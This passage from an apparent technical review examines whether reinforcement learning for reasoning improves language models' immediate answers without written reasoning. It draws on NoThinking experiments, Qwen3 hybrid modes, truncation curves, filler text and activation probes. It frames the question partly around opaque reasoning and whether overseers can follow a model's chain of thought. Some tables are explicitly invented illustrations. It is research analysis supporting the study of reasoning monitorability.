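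The result may not carry over to mathematics either. On MATH, MedQA and GPQA, which test mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science with short prompts, immediate and reasoned answers did not agree more often during training. Immediate answers could still have improved somewhat, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but if they had improved on the same problems as the reasoned ones, agreement should have risen. The difference would make sense if training mainly taught the agents to find an action that their prompts made almost obvious, since a competition problem rarely makes its answer obvious.

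### Questions that combine several facts

Answering a multi-hop question requires more than one fact, usually in order. Redwood Research asked models to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age when he died. The model has to find 92 and 76 and add them to get 168 before writing anything. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts. Two older models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were also right every time if the prompt included ten solved examples or repeated the question five times.

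In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. After adding 76 and 6 to get 82, it must also recall that element 82 is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler text before the answer.

These scores are all D1. Anthropic and Google haven't released versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, and two questions are a very small test. The results show that reasoning training doesn't always destroy this ability, since these models have had a great deal of that training, but they can't show that the training helped. Larger models with better pretraining would also know the facts more firmly, which makes the facts easier to combine in one pass.

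Multi-hop questions may also benefit less than single-fact questions, for the same reason as multi-step arithmetic. Practice at single steps might strengthen both lookups without making either finish early enough in the forward pass for the addition to use its result.

### Plain recall

Several studies report large gains in factual recall after reinforcement learning for reasoning, even though a question about a single fact seems to leave nothing to work out. Most of these gains are for answers given after written reasoning.

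Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of released models. In one test, the models had to give the meaning of medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. A reasoning model tends to write out its path down the classification, from the chapter to the range 57.0–57.99 to the procedure, with each step narrowing the next lookup. An ordinary model usually just guesses the meaning.

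With a prompt that asked for only the final answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% on the medical codes and R1 scored 77.8%. The instruction applied only to the reply, and R1 still reasoned before replying. V3's score is therefore close to a measure of immediate answers before reasoning training (D0), while R1's measures answers with written reasoning after that training (C1). When the researchers told both models to write out the hierarchy first, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%. R1's lead fell from about 24 points to 7.5 once V3 also wrote before answering, which suggests that R1's main advantage was in using written reasoning to search its memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that these pairs don't isolate reinforcement learning, since the models may also differ in other training stages.

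In a controlled experiment, they also trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts that were probably absent from its pretraining data, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so the training couldn't have supplied the test answers. GRPO raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, against 0.96% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The 0% baseline is artificial because the test included only facts the model had just got wrong, and it would get some right by luck on another try. The fine-tuning result suggests that luck explains no more than about one percentage point of the gain. Reinforcement learning clearly improved access to stored facts here, but testing whether it improved immediate access would require making the model answer without written reasoning both before and after training.

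*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, on trivia questions with its reasoning on. According to Columbia University's summary of the work, *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, recall on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model also improved on other question sets, by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on the very hard SimpleQA. The researchers measured all these gains with reasoning on.

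With an empty thinking block, the original model scored 45.2% on TriviaQA. The paper gives no such score for the trained model, but some of its responses suggest that it would have done better. When asked whose first works appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model went back and forth between wrong names and settled on one of them. The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." If many responses were like that, the training must have strengthened the model's ability to answer with almost no reasoning.

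In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off during both training and testing. They trained models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers to single-fact questions, told the models to give only a short answer, and removed every test question that asked about a fact from the training set.

| Model | Natural Questions, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after | SimpleQA, before → after |
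|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The models could already produce most of these answers before training. The researchers drew up to 256 answers per question from the original models and calculated pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. The trained models often did as well with one or two answers as the original models did with 16 or 32, and with 256 answers the original models nearly caught up. Training turned correct answers that the model rarely gave into its most likely answers. If the model's first answer was wrong but 9 to 16 of 128 sampled answers were correct, training fixed it about 52% of the time. If none of the 128 was correct, training fixed it 6% to 13% of the time.

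Immediate-answer scores improved a lot after this training, but the model was trained on immediate answers, so the whole update came from the term that pure reasoning training leaves out. The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve single-pass recall, but not that rewarding long chains of thought has the same effect. It also shows that an immediate-answer score can greatly understate the knowledge in a model's weights, which makes any before-and-after difference in reasoning models harder to interpret.

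### Lost ability and unfamiliar format

If a model's immediate answers get worse during reasoning training, the model may have lost the ability to work them out in one pass, or it may still have that ability but lack recent training in answering without reasoning first.

The trivia experiment with GPT-OSS-20B shows how large a format effect can be. The researchers scored each reply twice, by whether it matched the expected answer exactly and by whether another model could extract the right answer from it. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 27 points, whereas extracted answers rose by 10 points. Much of the larger gain must have come from stating known answers in the expected form, so exact matches alone would greatly overstate how much the model's recall had improved. Training that moved a model away from the expected form would instead make it appear to have lost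 an ability it still had.

The simplest step toward ruling out format effects is to prefill the start of the answer, as He and colleagues did with an opening bracket and Liu and colleagues did with an action tag. The model then can't refuse, explain or run out of tokens before answering. But the situation is still unfamiliar to a model that has always had a thousand tokens of reasoning to copy its answer from, so it may write something useless after the bracket.

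Worked examples help the model follow the format, because each one shows a question followed directly by an answer. Redwood Research found that ten examples were enough to bring Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to a perfect score on the uranium question. But repeating the question five times worked equally well, even though repetition gives no information about the format. Format therefore accounts for only part of the gain from a longer prompt, and a tester should give the same prompt to the model as it was before reasoning training.

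The strongest check is to fine-tune the model briefly on answers without written reasoning. If a few hundred easy examples restore the score on hard problems that the examples don't resemble, the model already had the ability, because questions about capital cities, for example, can't teach competition mathematics. The invented figures below show what a tester might see in each case. In the last row, both the earlier and the later model have had the same fine-tuning.

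| How the tester gets an immediate answer | Before reasoning training | After, if only the format is unfamiliar | After, if the ability is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Prefilled answer | 31% | 23% | 19% |
| Ten worked examples | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| Brief fine-tuning on bare answers | 33% | 32% | 21% |

Someone who stopped at the first row would report a 12-point loss in both cases.

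Fine-tuning might teach the ability it is meant to reveal. The recall experiments by Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. Supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs changed scores on new questions by between −1.2 and +6.0 points, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of data added as much as 16. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on unrelated questions is therefore safer than reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning both models in the same way should cancel most of the remaining effect.

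One result from He and colleagues shows why these checks matter. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B with a reward only for the format of its answer. After 750 steps it scored 1% on MATH-500 under every condition, including with its own full reasoning, while other checkpoints of the same model scored 20% to 30% with immediate answers. The model may have lost its mathematical ability entirely, or it may equally have learned to put something other than the answer inside the brackets. The score would be the same in both cases, but ten worked examples would probably have been enough to tell which had happened.

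### The missing experiment

A single reinforcement learning run with immediate answers tested throughout would settle the question. It should start from a base model and skip supervised fine-tuning, as R1-Zero did, so that fine-tuning can't be the cause of any change. The researchers would reward only correct answers that follow written reasoning, and save checkpoints at step 0 and then at widening intervals, such as steps 25, 50, 100, 200 and so on into the thousands.

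The researchers would test each checkpoint on the same newly written problems in three groups: arithmetic with one to six steps, questions that combine two or three facts, and single facts. They would report results in the first two groups by number of steps or facts, since an average can hide opposite changes. They would also measure accuracy with written reasoning to confirm that the training was working. The run in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 85% to 78% would fail that check.

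Comparisons of immediate answers before and after reasoning training would need more problems than usual. If 15% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two checkpoints, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.15 ÷ N) for N problems, which is 1.7 percentage points for 500 problems and 0.9 for 2,000. A 3-point loss would therefore be hard to tell from chance with 500 problems but fairly clear with 2,000 in each group.

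To control for format, the researchers would copy every checkpoint, including the one from step 0, and fine-tune each copy on the same few hundred bare answers to unrelated questions. They would test the copies and then discard them, so the main run would not be affected. If immediate answers got worse in the main run but stayed level in the copies, the decline would be due only to the answer format. If the copies got worse too, that would be good evidence of erosion. If the copies improved steadily from one checkpoint to the next, training on written reasoning would have made the forward pass more capable, which is the most important result for opaque reasoning.

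A second run with random rewards would show how much the scores drift when there is nothing to learn. A third run that rewarded immediate answers directly would show how much they could improve. Without the third run, unchanged scores could mean either that reasoning training has no effect on immediate answers or that those answers were already as good as the model's layers allow.

The whole programme would take a lot of resources, but parts of it would take few. Running the test from He and colleagues on the original Qwen3-8B would supply their missing step 0 result. Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DeepCoder-14B-Preview, with the same ten worked examples and no reasoning, would require no training.

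## Reasoning models run with an empty thinking block

Researchers have rarely tested immediate answers before and after reasoning training, but they have often tested reasoning models with an empty thinking block. Developers also publish no-thinking scores for their hybrid models. These scores can be surprisingly high, but they depend heavily on what the model writes after the block closes, where it can still work through the problem.

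### The NoThinking experiments

The best-known tests are the NoThinking experiments that Ma and colleagues published in April 2025. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In its normal mode, they prompted it to think carefully and reason step by step. For NoThinking, they prompted it to answer "directly without any thinking process" and filled in the thinking block themselves with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. They compared both modes with Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture, and repeated the AIME tests on distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

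Four of the seven benchmarks were sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and part of OlympiadBench), and one, LiveCodeBench, tested programming. In the other two, MiniF2F and ProofNet, the model had to write a proof that the proof-checking program Lean would accept.

With no limit on length, a single NoThinking reply was less accurate than full thinking on the mathematics and programming sets. On the two proof sets it was about as accurate and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that a formal proof is itself written reasoning. The model has to write out the argument for Lean to check, so an empty thinking block removes the search for a proof but not the derivation, and these sets have no equivalent of an immediate answer.

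The most quoted result comes from a comparison at matched token budgets. The researchers ran NoThinking first, recorded its average length, and then capped full thinking slightly below that. A model that reached the cap had to answer immediately. On AMC 2023, with about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% and full thinking scored 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, NoThinking was also ahead on the other mathematics sets, but not on LiveCodeBench. At around 3,500 tokens, full thinking was more accurate on a single try.

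This comparison reasonably shows what a user gets for 700 tokens, but the model writes out reasoning in both modes. NoThinking uses its tokens for a short, complete solution, while full thinking uses them to start a search that may need several thousand, and then the tester stops it. The 22-point lead is therefore better evidence of how each mode uses a small budget than of whether the model needs to write out its reasoning, and truncation also has effects of its own.

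With repeated sampling, NoThinking also caught up on the sets where it trailed at pass@1, matching full thinking by the largest k tested (64 for the AIME and AMC sets, 16 for OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench). With a cap of 3,500 tokens on AIME 2025, repeated sampling solved 53.7% of the problems with NoThinking and 40.0% with full thinking. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. It seems the model can often find a short solution, and the long search mostly helps it find one reliably.

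Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, also caught up at large k on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, so a high pass@k on those sets doesn't require a reasoning model. It stayed well behind on both AIME sets and LiveCodeBench.

Ma and colleagues were mainly interested in speed, and they found a practical use for NoThinking in repeated sampling. A system can generate many short replies at the same time and use the model's confidence to choose one. On OlympiadBench, this scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for a single full-thinking response, with about a ninth of the waiting time. But none of these results measures the effect of reinforcement learning, because the 32-billion-parameter model learned to reason by imitating R1's output.

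### What the model still writes

One of the problems in the paper asks for the product xy, where x and y are both greater than 1 and

log_x(yˣ) = log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10

With full thinking, the response took 6,099 tokens. With NoThinking it took 373. Both reached the correct answer, 25. After the closed thinking block, the shorter reply goes through these steps:

1. The first equation gives x · log_x(y) = 10, so log_x(y) = 10/x.
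2. The second gives 4y · log_y(x) = 10, so log_y(x) = 5/(2y).
3. The two logarithms are reciprocals of each other, so 10/x = 2y/5.
4. Multiplying out, 2xy = 50, so xy = 25.

This is the full solution a textbook would print. Each line depends on earlier ones, and the number 25 doesn't appear until the end. An overseer could follow the whole argument.

Most of the extra length in the other response is checking. It reaches xy = 25 early by almost the same route, then tries x = y = 5, which fails, and solves numerically for an intermediate value before settling on 25 again. With the empty block, the model skipped this checking and still reached the same answer on this problem.

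A programming example in the same paper shows a similar pattern. The task is to decide whether a single swap can put three cards in the order a, b, c. The NoThinking response, at 256 tokens, explains in prose that one swap is enough when exactly two cards are out of place, then gives code for that rule. The full-thinking response, at 3,326 tokens, also tries counting misplaced cards but miscounts them in "cba", abandons that approach and ends with a program that tries every swap. Both programs work.

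### How Qwen3 acquired its two modes

Hybrid models are trained to answer without written reasoning, unlike a distilled model with a sentence pasted into its thinking block. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists eight models with hybrid or adaptive thinking from seven companies, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 is the most useful here because the Qwen team published scores from partway through its training.

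According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages after pretraining:

1. **Cold start.** The model learns to imitate long chains of thought. The team removed any question that an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so this stage concentrated on problems where writing helps.
2. **Reasoning training.** The team applied GRPO to 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the 235-billion-parameter model went from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024.
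3. **Thinking Mode Fusion.** Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of two kinds of example merges the modes. The thinking examples are responses that the stage 2 model wrote itself. The no-thinking examples are replies to a wide range of requests, including mathematics and coding, and each comes after an empty thinking block. The model learns from them to treat an empty block as a cue for an ordinary reply.
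4. **General reinforcement learning.** Rewards cover more than 20 kinds of task, including switching modes on request.

The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages.

| Test | Thinking, after stage 2 | Thinking, after stage 3 | Thinking, after stage 4 | No-thinking, after stage 3 | No-thinking, after stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 81.9% | 81.4% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
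| LiveCodeBench | 68.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.4% | 50.4% | 54.6% |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 86.7% | 85.7% |

The model only learned to answer without thinking in stage 3, so it has no scores for that mode from earlier stages. These figures therefore don't show how reasoning training affected replies without a thinking block. The thinking mode lost about 2 points on AIME when the modes were merged, and the no-thinking mode gained 2.5 points in the last stage. Both changes are tiny next to the 50-point gap between the modes. But in the team's test of creative writing at a set length, the finished model scored higher without thinking (87.3) than with it (73.5).

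Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer did not go through the four stages. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also describes, they learned both modes by imitating the larger models. This includes Qwen3-8B, which features in so many experiments. Here are the finished models' scores, with thinking first and no-thinking second:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
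| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7% / 40.1% | 98.0% / 91.2% | 92.7% / 89.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% / 31.0% | 97.2% / 88.6% | 90.9% / 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% / 29.1% | 97.4% / 87.4% | 87.5% / 79.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% / 13.4% | 93.4% / 73.0% | 73.9% / 64.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7% / 3.4% | 77.6% / 55.2% | 55.6% / 44.6% |

On AIME, turning thinking off cuts accuracy by more than half at every model size. On the easier MATH-500, the larger models lose less than 10 points. The Qwen team let the models write up to 32,768 tokens in either mode, and up to 38,912 on AIME, so they could still reason in their answers with thinking off. The small loss on MATH-500 therefore doesn't show that written reasoning is optional.

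Qwen3-32B's 31.0% on AIME is also well above the 18.9% of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model more than twice its size. Reasoning training may have contributed to the gap, but this comparison can't isolate its effect, because Qwen3 had different pretraining and its stage 3 taught the no-thinking mode directly with examples that included mathematics.

The successor, Qwen3.5, also has two modes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports independent scores for it on a spatial reasoning task. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 67.0% with thinking and 53.4% without. If chance is about 50%, it did little better than guessing without thinking. The 4-billion-parameter version did worse with thinking, scoring 54.0% against 58.6% without. The 9-billion-parameter version scored exactly 49.0% in every run without thinking, and its other scores match those of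 a model that gives the same answer to every two-option question.

### Self-recovery

Models given an empty thinking block sometimes still reason at length in the visible reply. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, prefilled the same kind of sentence and sampled 256 replies to each problem. The model went back to long, exploratory reasoning in 9.4% of replies on MATH-500, about 20% on OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, and 42.6% on AIME 2024. The researchers call this behaviour Continue-Thinking and attribute it to an "internal self-recovery mechanism".

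Replies that resumed thinking account for much of what the model could solve without a thinking block. Averaged over the four sets, pass@256 was nearly the same with full thinking (86.4%) as without it (85.0%). When Zhang and colleagues excluded the replies that had resumed thinking, the score without a thinking block fell to 75.0%. On AIME 2024 it fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, or from 22 of the 30 problems to 14. Part of the drop comes from having fewer attempts left, though nearly 150 per problem remained on average. Ma and colleagues saw NoThinking catch up with full thinking at large k on similar models, and some of their successes were probably also long searches that had moved into the reply.

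Zhang and colleagues take the higher rate on harder sets as a sign that the model has a rough sense of difficulty. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report some evidence against this in *Learning When to Think*. They opened the thinking block with only an ellipsis, and a distilled model sometimes closed the block immediately and sometimes reasoned at length. How often it skipped the thinking showed no clear trend across eight difficulty levels of MATH problems. The two studies measured different behaviour, so both results could hold. A model might be unable to judge a problem's difficulty in advance but still start searching when a short solution goes wrong, which would happen more often on hard problems.

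Reply lengths support the same conclusion, and measuring them doesn't require classifying the text. In the table, the Qwen3-8B data come from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), and DeepScaleR is the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model after further reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Full thinking | No-thinking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 27.5%, 17,322 tokens | 15.8%, 5,793 tokens | Tu and colleagues |
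| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | 42.3%, 9,326 tokens | 23.8%, 4,682 tokens | Tu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 63%, 11,394 tokens | 24%, 4,062 tokens | *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after GRPO, AIME 2024 | 56.0%, 12,328 tokens | 27.7%, 3,546 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after GRPO, GSM8K | 91.6%, 1,732 tokens | 86.7%, 260 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |

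The model still wrote 260 tokens on GSM8K, which consists of primary-school word problems much like the pencil problem. On AIME, the "no-thinking" replies are several thousand tokens long.

How well the instruction works also depends on how the model learned to reason. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after being told to skip to the final answer, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning followed the instruction. The same prompt may remove a lot of reasoning from one model and very little from another, which makes their no-thinking scores hard to compare. Results on distilled models also probably understate how much reasoning a model trained like R1-Zero would write.

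Developers can make the replies shorter. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* trained hybrid models on increasing amounts of data, and their no-thinking replies got much shorter while accuracy stayed roughly level. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the two modes within the model's architecture. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, this cut a Qwen3-4B model's no-thinking replies from 264 tokens to 180, while accuracy went from 86.7% to 86.6%. Some of the text in these replies is evidently padding, at least on multiple-choice questions, but 180 tokens is still enough for several steps of working.

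Training can also lead a model to reason in its reply. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), an audit of hybrid models, describes earlier work in which a model earned a higher reward for replies with a closed thinking block, so it learned to close the block and then think in the reply. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, this kind of leakage accounts for a large part of the gains from reinforcement learning in no-thinking mode.

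### A fair pair in no-thinking mode

Tu and colleagues also happened to test two models that allow a fair comparison before and after reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR was made from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using only reinforcement learning, with thinking turned on. They ran both models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Average over five sets | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR |
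|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 48.6%, 10,633 tokens | 56.7%, 5,817 tokens |
| No-thinking | 37.5%, 2,528 tokens | 44.6%, 2,403 tokens |

Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought raised accuracy by 7 points without thinking and by 8 points with full thinking. No-thinking accuracy improved on all five test sets, from 2.7 points on Minerva to 9.4 on AMC 2023. The no-thinking replies became slightly shorter on average, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from the model resuming its thinking more often. Replies got shorter on the AIME and AMC sets, hardly changed in length on MATH and OlympiadBench, and roughly doubled in length on Minerva.

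This is the clearest evidence so far that reasoning training carries over to another way of answering. It fits the theoretical idea that practice makes individual steps more reliable, since a short prose solution uses many of the same steps as a long one. However, the evidence comes from only one small model, which had already learned to reason by imitation. The average reply also contains 2,400 tokens of text, so the gain could come entirely from what the model writes.

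### From brief working to none

Let N be a model's accuracy in no-thinking mode, alongside C for full written reasoning and D for immediate answers. The gap between C and D then has two parts:

C − D = (C − N) + (N − D)

The first part is what the thinking block adds to an ordinary reply, and the second is what the working in that reply adds to a bare answer. Developers publish C and N, so their results show only the first part.

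For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, C is 97.4% and N is 87.4%. The released model has no published D, but He and colleagues' further-trained checkpoints scored 27% to 30% with immediate answers. Taking D as 30%, the thinking block accounts for 10 points of the gap between C and D, and the working in the reply for about 57. The further training and different test settings make this a rough estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Qwen3-8B therefore probably gets most of these problems wrong when it can't write anything, even though comparing only C and N would suggest that it could nearly do without written reasoning.

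A high N therefore shows that the model can solve the problem with brief written working, not that it can do so inside one forward pass. A rise in N also does not mean that D has risen. A model that may write some working usually does at least as well as one that may not, so N is a rough upper bound on D and can rise while D stays the same.

To find out what happens in the forward pass, a tester has to control the reply as well as the thinking block. One way is to fix how many tokens of working the model writes before it must answer, for example 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens on the same unpublished problems. With zero tokens, the model would have to answer 25 to the logarithm problem before writing any equation. Accuracy would start close to N and stay nearly flat if the model solved the problems internally, but would start low and rise with the allowance if it depended on writing out the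 steps. The test should count single attempts and report the length of every reply so readers can see whether the limit held.

DeepScaleR and the model it was trained from would be good models to test because their scores in thinking and no-thinking mode are already known. Running each with a zero allowance would supply the missing D0 and D1. If D rose along with N, the training would have improved what the model can do before it writes anything. If D stayed level, the 7-point gain would have come from better written steps.

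## Reasoning cut short or replaced by filler

A tester can let a model finish its reasoning without a preset length limit, then cut the text partway and ask for the answer at that point. Cutting at many places shows how much of the reasoning the answer depends on. A second kind of test keeps the length of the text but replaces the reasoning with dots or a count from 1 to 300.

### How to read a truncation curve

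*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) sets out the truncation test formally. In plain terms:

1. The model answers a question with full reasoning, and the tester saves the chain of thought.
2. The tester keeps only the first part of the chain, such as the first 20%.
3. After the cut, the tester inserts a signal that ends the thinking, so the model has to answer from what is left.
4. The tester repeats this for other fractions and many questions, and plots accuracy against the fraction kept.

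These invented results show two common shapes:

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | 76% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Competition problems | 12% | 14% | 19% | 30% | 58% | 80% |

The recall curve plateaus early. The model gets 76% right with none of its chain and only 6 points more with all of it, so it could answer most of the questions from the question alone. The competition curve rises late. The first 40% of the chain adds 7 points and the last 40% adds 50, which suggests that the model needs most of its written reasoning.

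If accuracy on the competition problems had jumped from 12% to 80% in the first fifth of the chain and only then plateaued, the model would still have needed written reasoning, but it would have finished early and spent the rest of the chain checking. Only the 0% point measures immediate answers, and only if the model can't write any working after the cut.

Averages can also mislead, because average accuracy can rise smoothly even when each question's answer flips abruptly from wrong to right, if the flips happen at different points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) therefore plots a separate curve for each of 16 reasoning chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote for one science question. The curve's shape can vary even between attempts at the same question.

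*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accounts for copying by counting how often the kept text already contains the correct answer. Suppose that when 30% of the chain is kept, accuracy is 60% and the correct answer appears in 25% of the kept texts. Copying can then explain at most 25 points of the accuracy. For the other 35 or more, the model must have worked out an answer it had not yet written, though it may have had only a step or two left, as in the truncated pencil problem.

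Removing the end of a reasoning chain often has little effect on accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes cutting chains at points where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. Removing the last segment reduced the number of tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Much of the later text was probably checking, since the test was easy for the model.

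### Early answering in 2023

The test is older than reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied it to a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained on human preferences but not to write long reasoning. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers truncated each chain after each sentence in turn and plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. They summarised the results as the area over this curve, which is 0 if no cut changes the answer.

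| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra questions. This model had no reasoning training, so such training can't explain its plateau on easy questions. A similar plateau in a newer model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training moved computation into the forward pass.

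It matters whether a study measures agreement or accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

### Cutting the chain at every tenth

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues ran a much larger version in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (January 2026), using five open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, with four options each, and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with up to ten. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length in tokens, then had the model produce exactly one token and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. With no chain, the model had to answer immediately, without any written reasoning.

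| Test | Blind guessing | Immediate answer | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 25% | 30.8% to 42.3% | 49.0% to 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10% | 40.4% to 50.4% | 61.1% to 79.4% |

The ranges cover the five models. On MMLU-Pro, immediate answers were right four or five times as often as random guesses, but on the harder science questions, the weakest model's immediate answers barely beat guessing. On both tests, accuracy rose along the whole reasoning chain, and fastest over the last 40%.

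More reasoning sometimes hurt. Models answered 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with their full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the share was 4% to 5%. One model, Qwen3-8B, also got noticeably worse over the last tenth of its reasoning chains. Ballon and colleagues traced this to a formatting command that the model wrote in 27% of its chains, which made it more likely to answer "A".

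Extra text could help a model even if it contains no relevant reasoning, for instance by giving the model more positions to compute over or by cueing it to adopt the style of careful work. To test this, the researchers replaced each partial chain with other text of the same length.

| Text in place of the chain | Change in accuracy from the immediate answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
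| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A chain written for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own chain with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Length and style therefore explain very little of the benefit. The small gain from shuffled chains may come from key terms, or the answer itself, surviving the shuffle. For these models and questions, most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from its statements about the question, in their original order. But the study tested all five models only after training, so it provides D1 and C1 and can't show how training changed either.

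### Anchoring to another model's mistakes

Ballon and colleagues also collected partial reasoning chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. The second model either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first.

| Test and condition | Right, 20% of chain | Right, 80% of chain | Same wrong answer, 20% of chain | Same wrong answer, 80% of chain |
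|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, at once | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, continuing | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, at once | 13.9–29.5% | 9.2–23.9% | 28.3–42.2% | 56.6–74.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, continuing | 46.4–69.4% | 21.2–45.4% | 14.2–23.9% | 40.2–60.3% |

Models were given 80% of a chain of reasoning that had led a first model to a wrong answer on a GPQA Diamond question. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance and repeated the first model's mistake more than half the time. These questions are harder than average, since the first model had already got them wrong, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation because the same models did much better when they could keep writing.

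An immediate answer after a partial chain thus depends heavily on the text already in the chain. A model that is wrong at the 40% mark might have answered correctly from the question alone. The 0% point is therefore a better measure of what the forward pass can do by itself than the middle of the curve.

### Answers that activations reveal early

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, but using a probe does not. A probe is a small classifier that can learn to predict the final answer from the model's activations as the model writes.

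*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial chains and judge from the text alone whether the reasoning model had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the chain, well before the answer was apparent from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, though less closely for GPT-OSS-120B than for R1.

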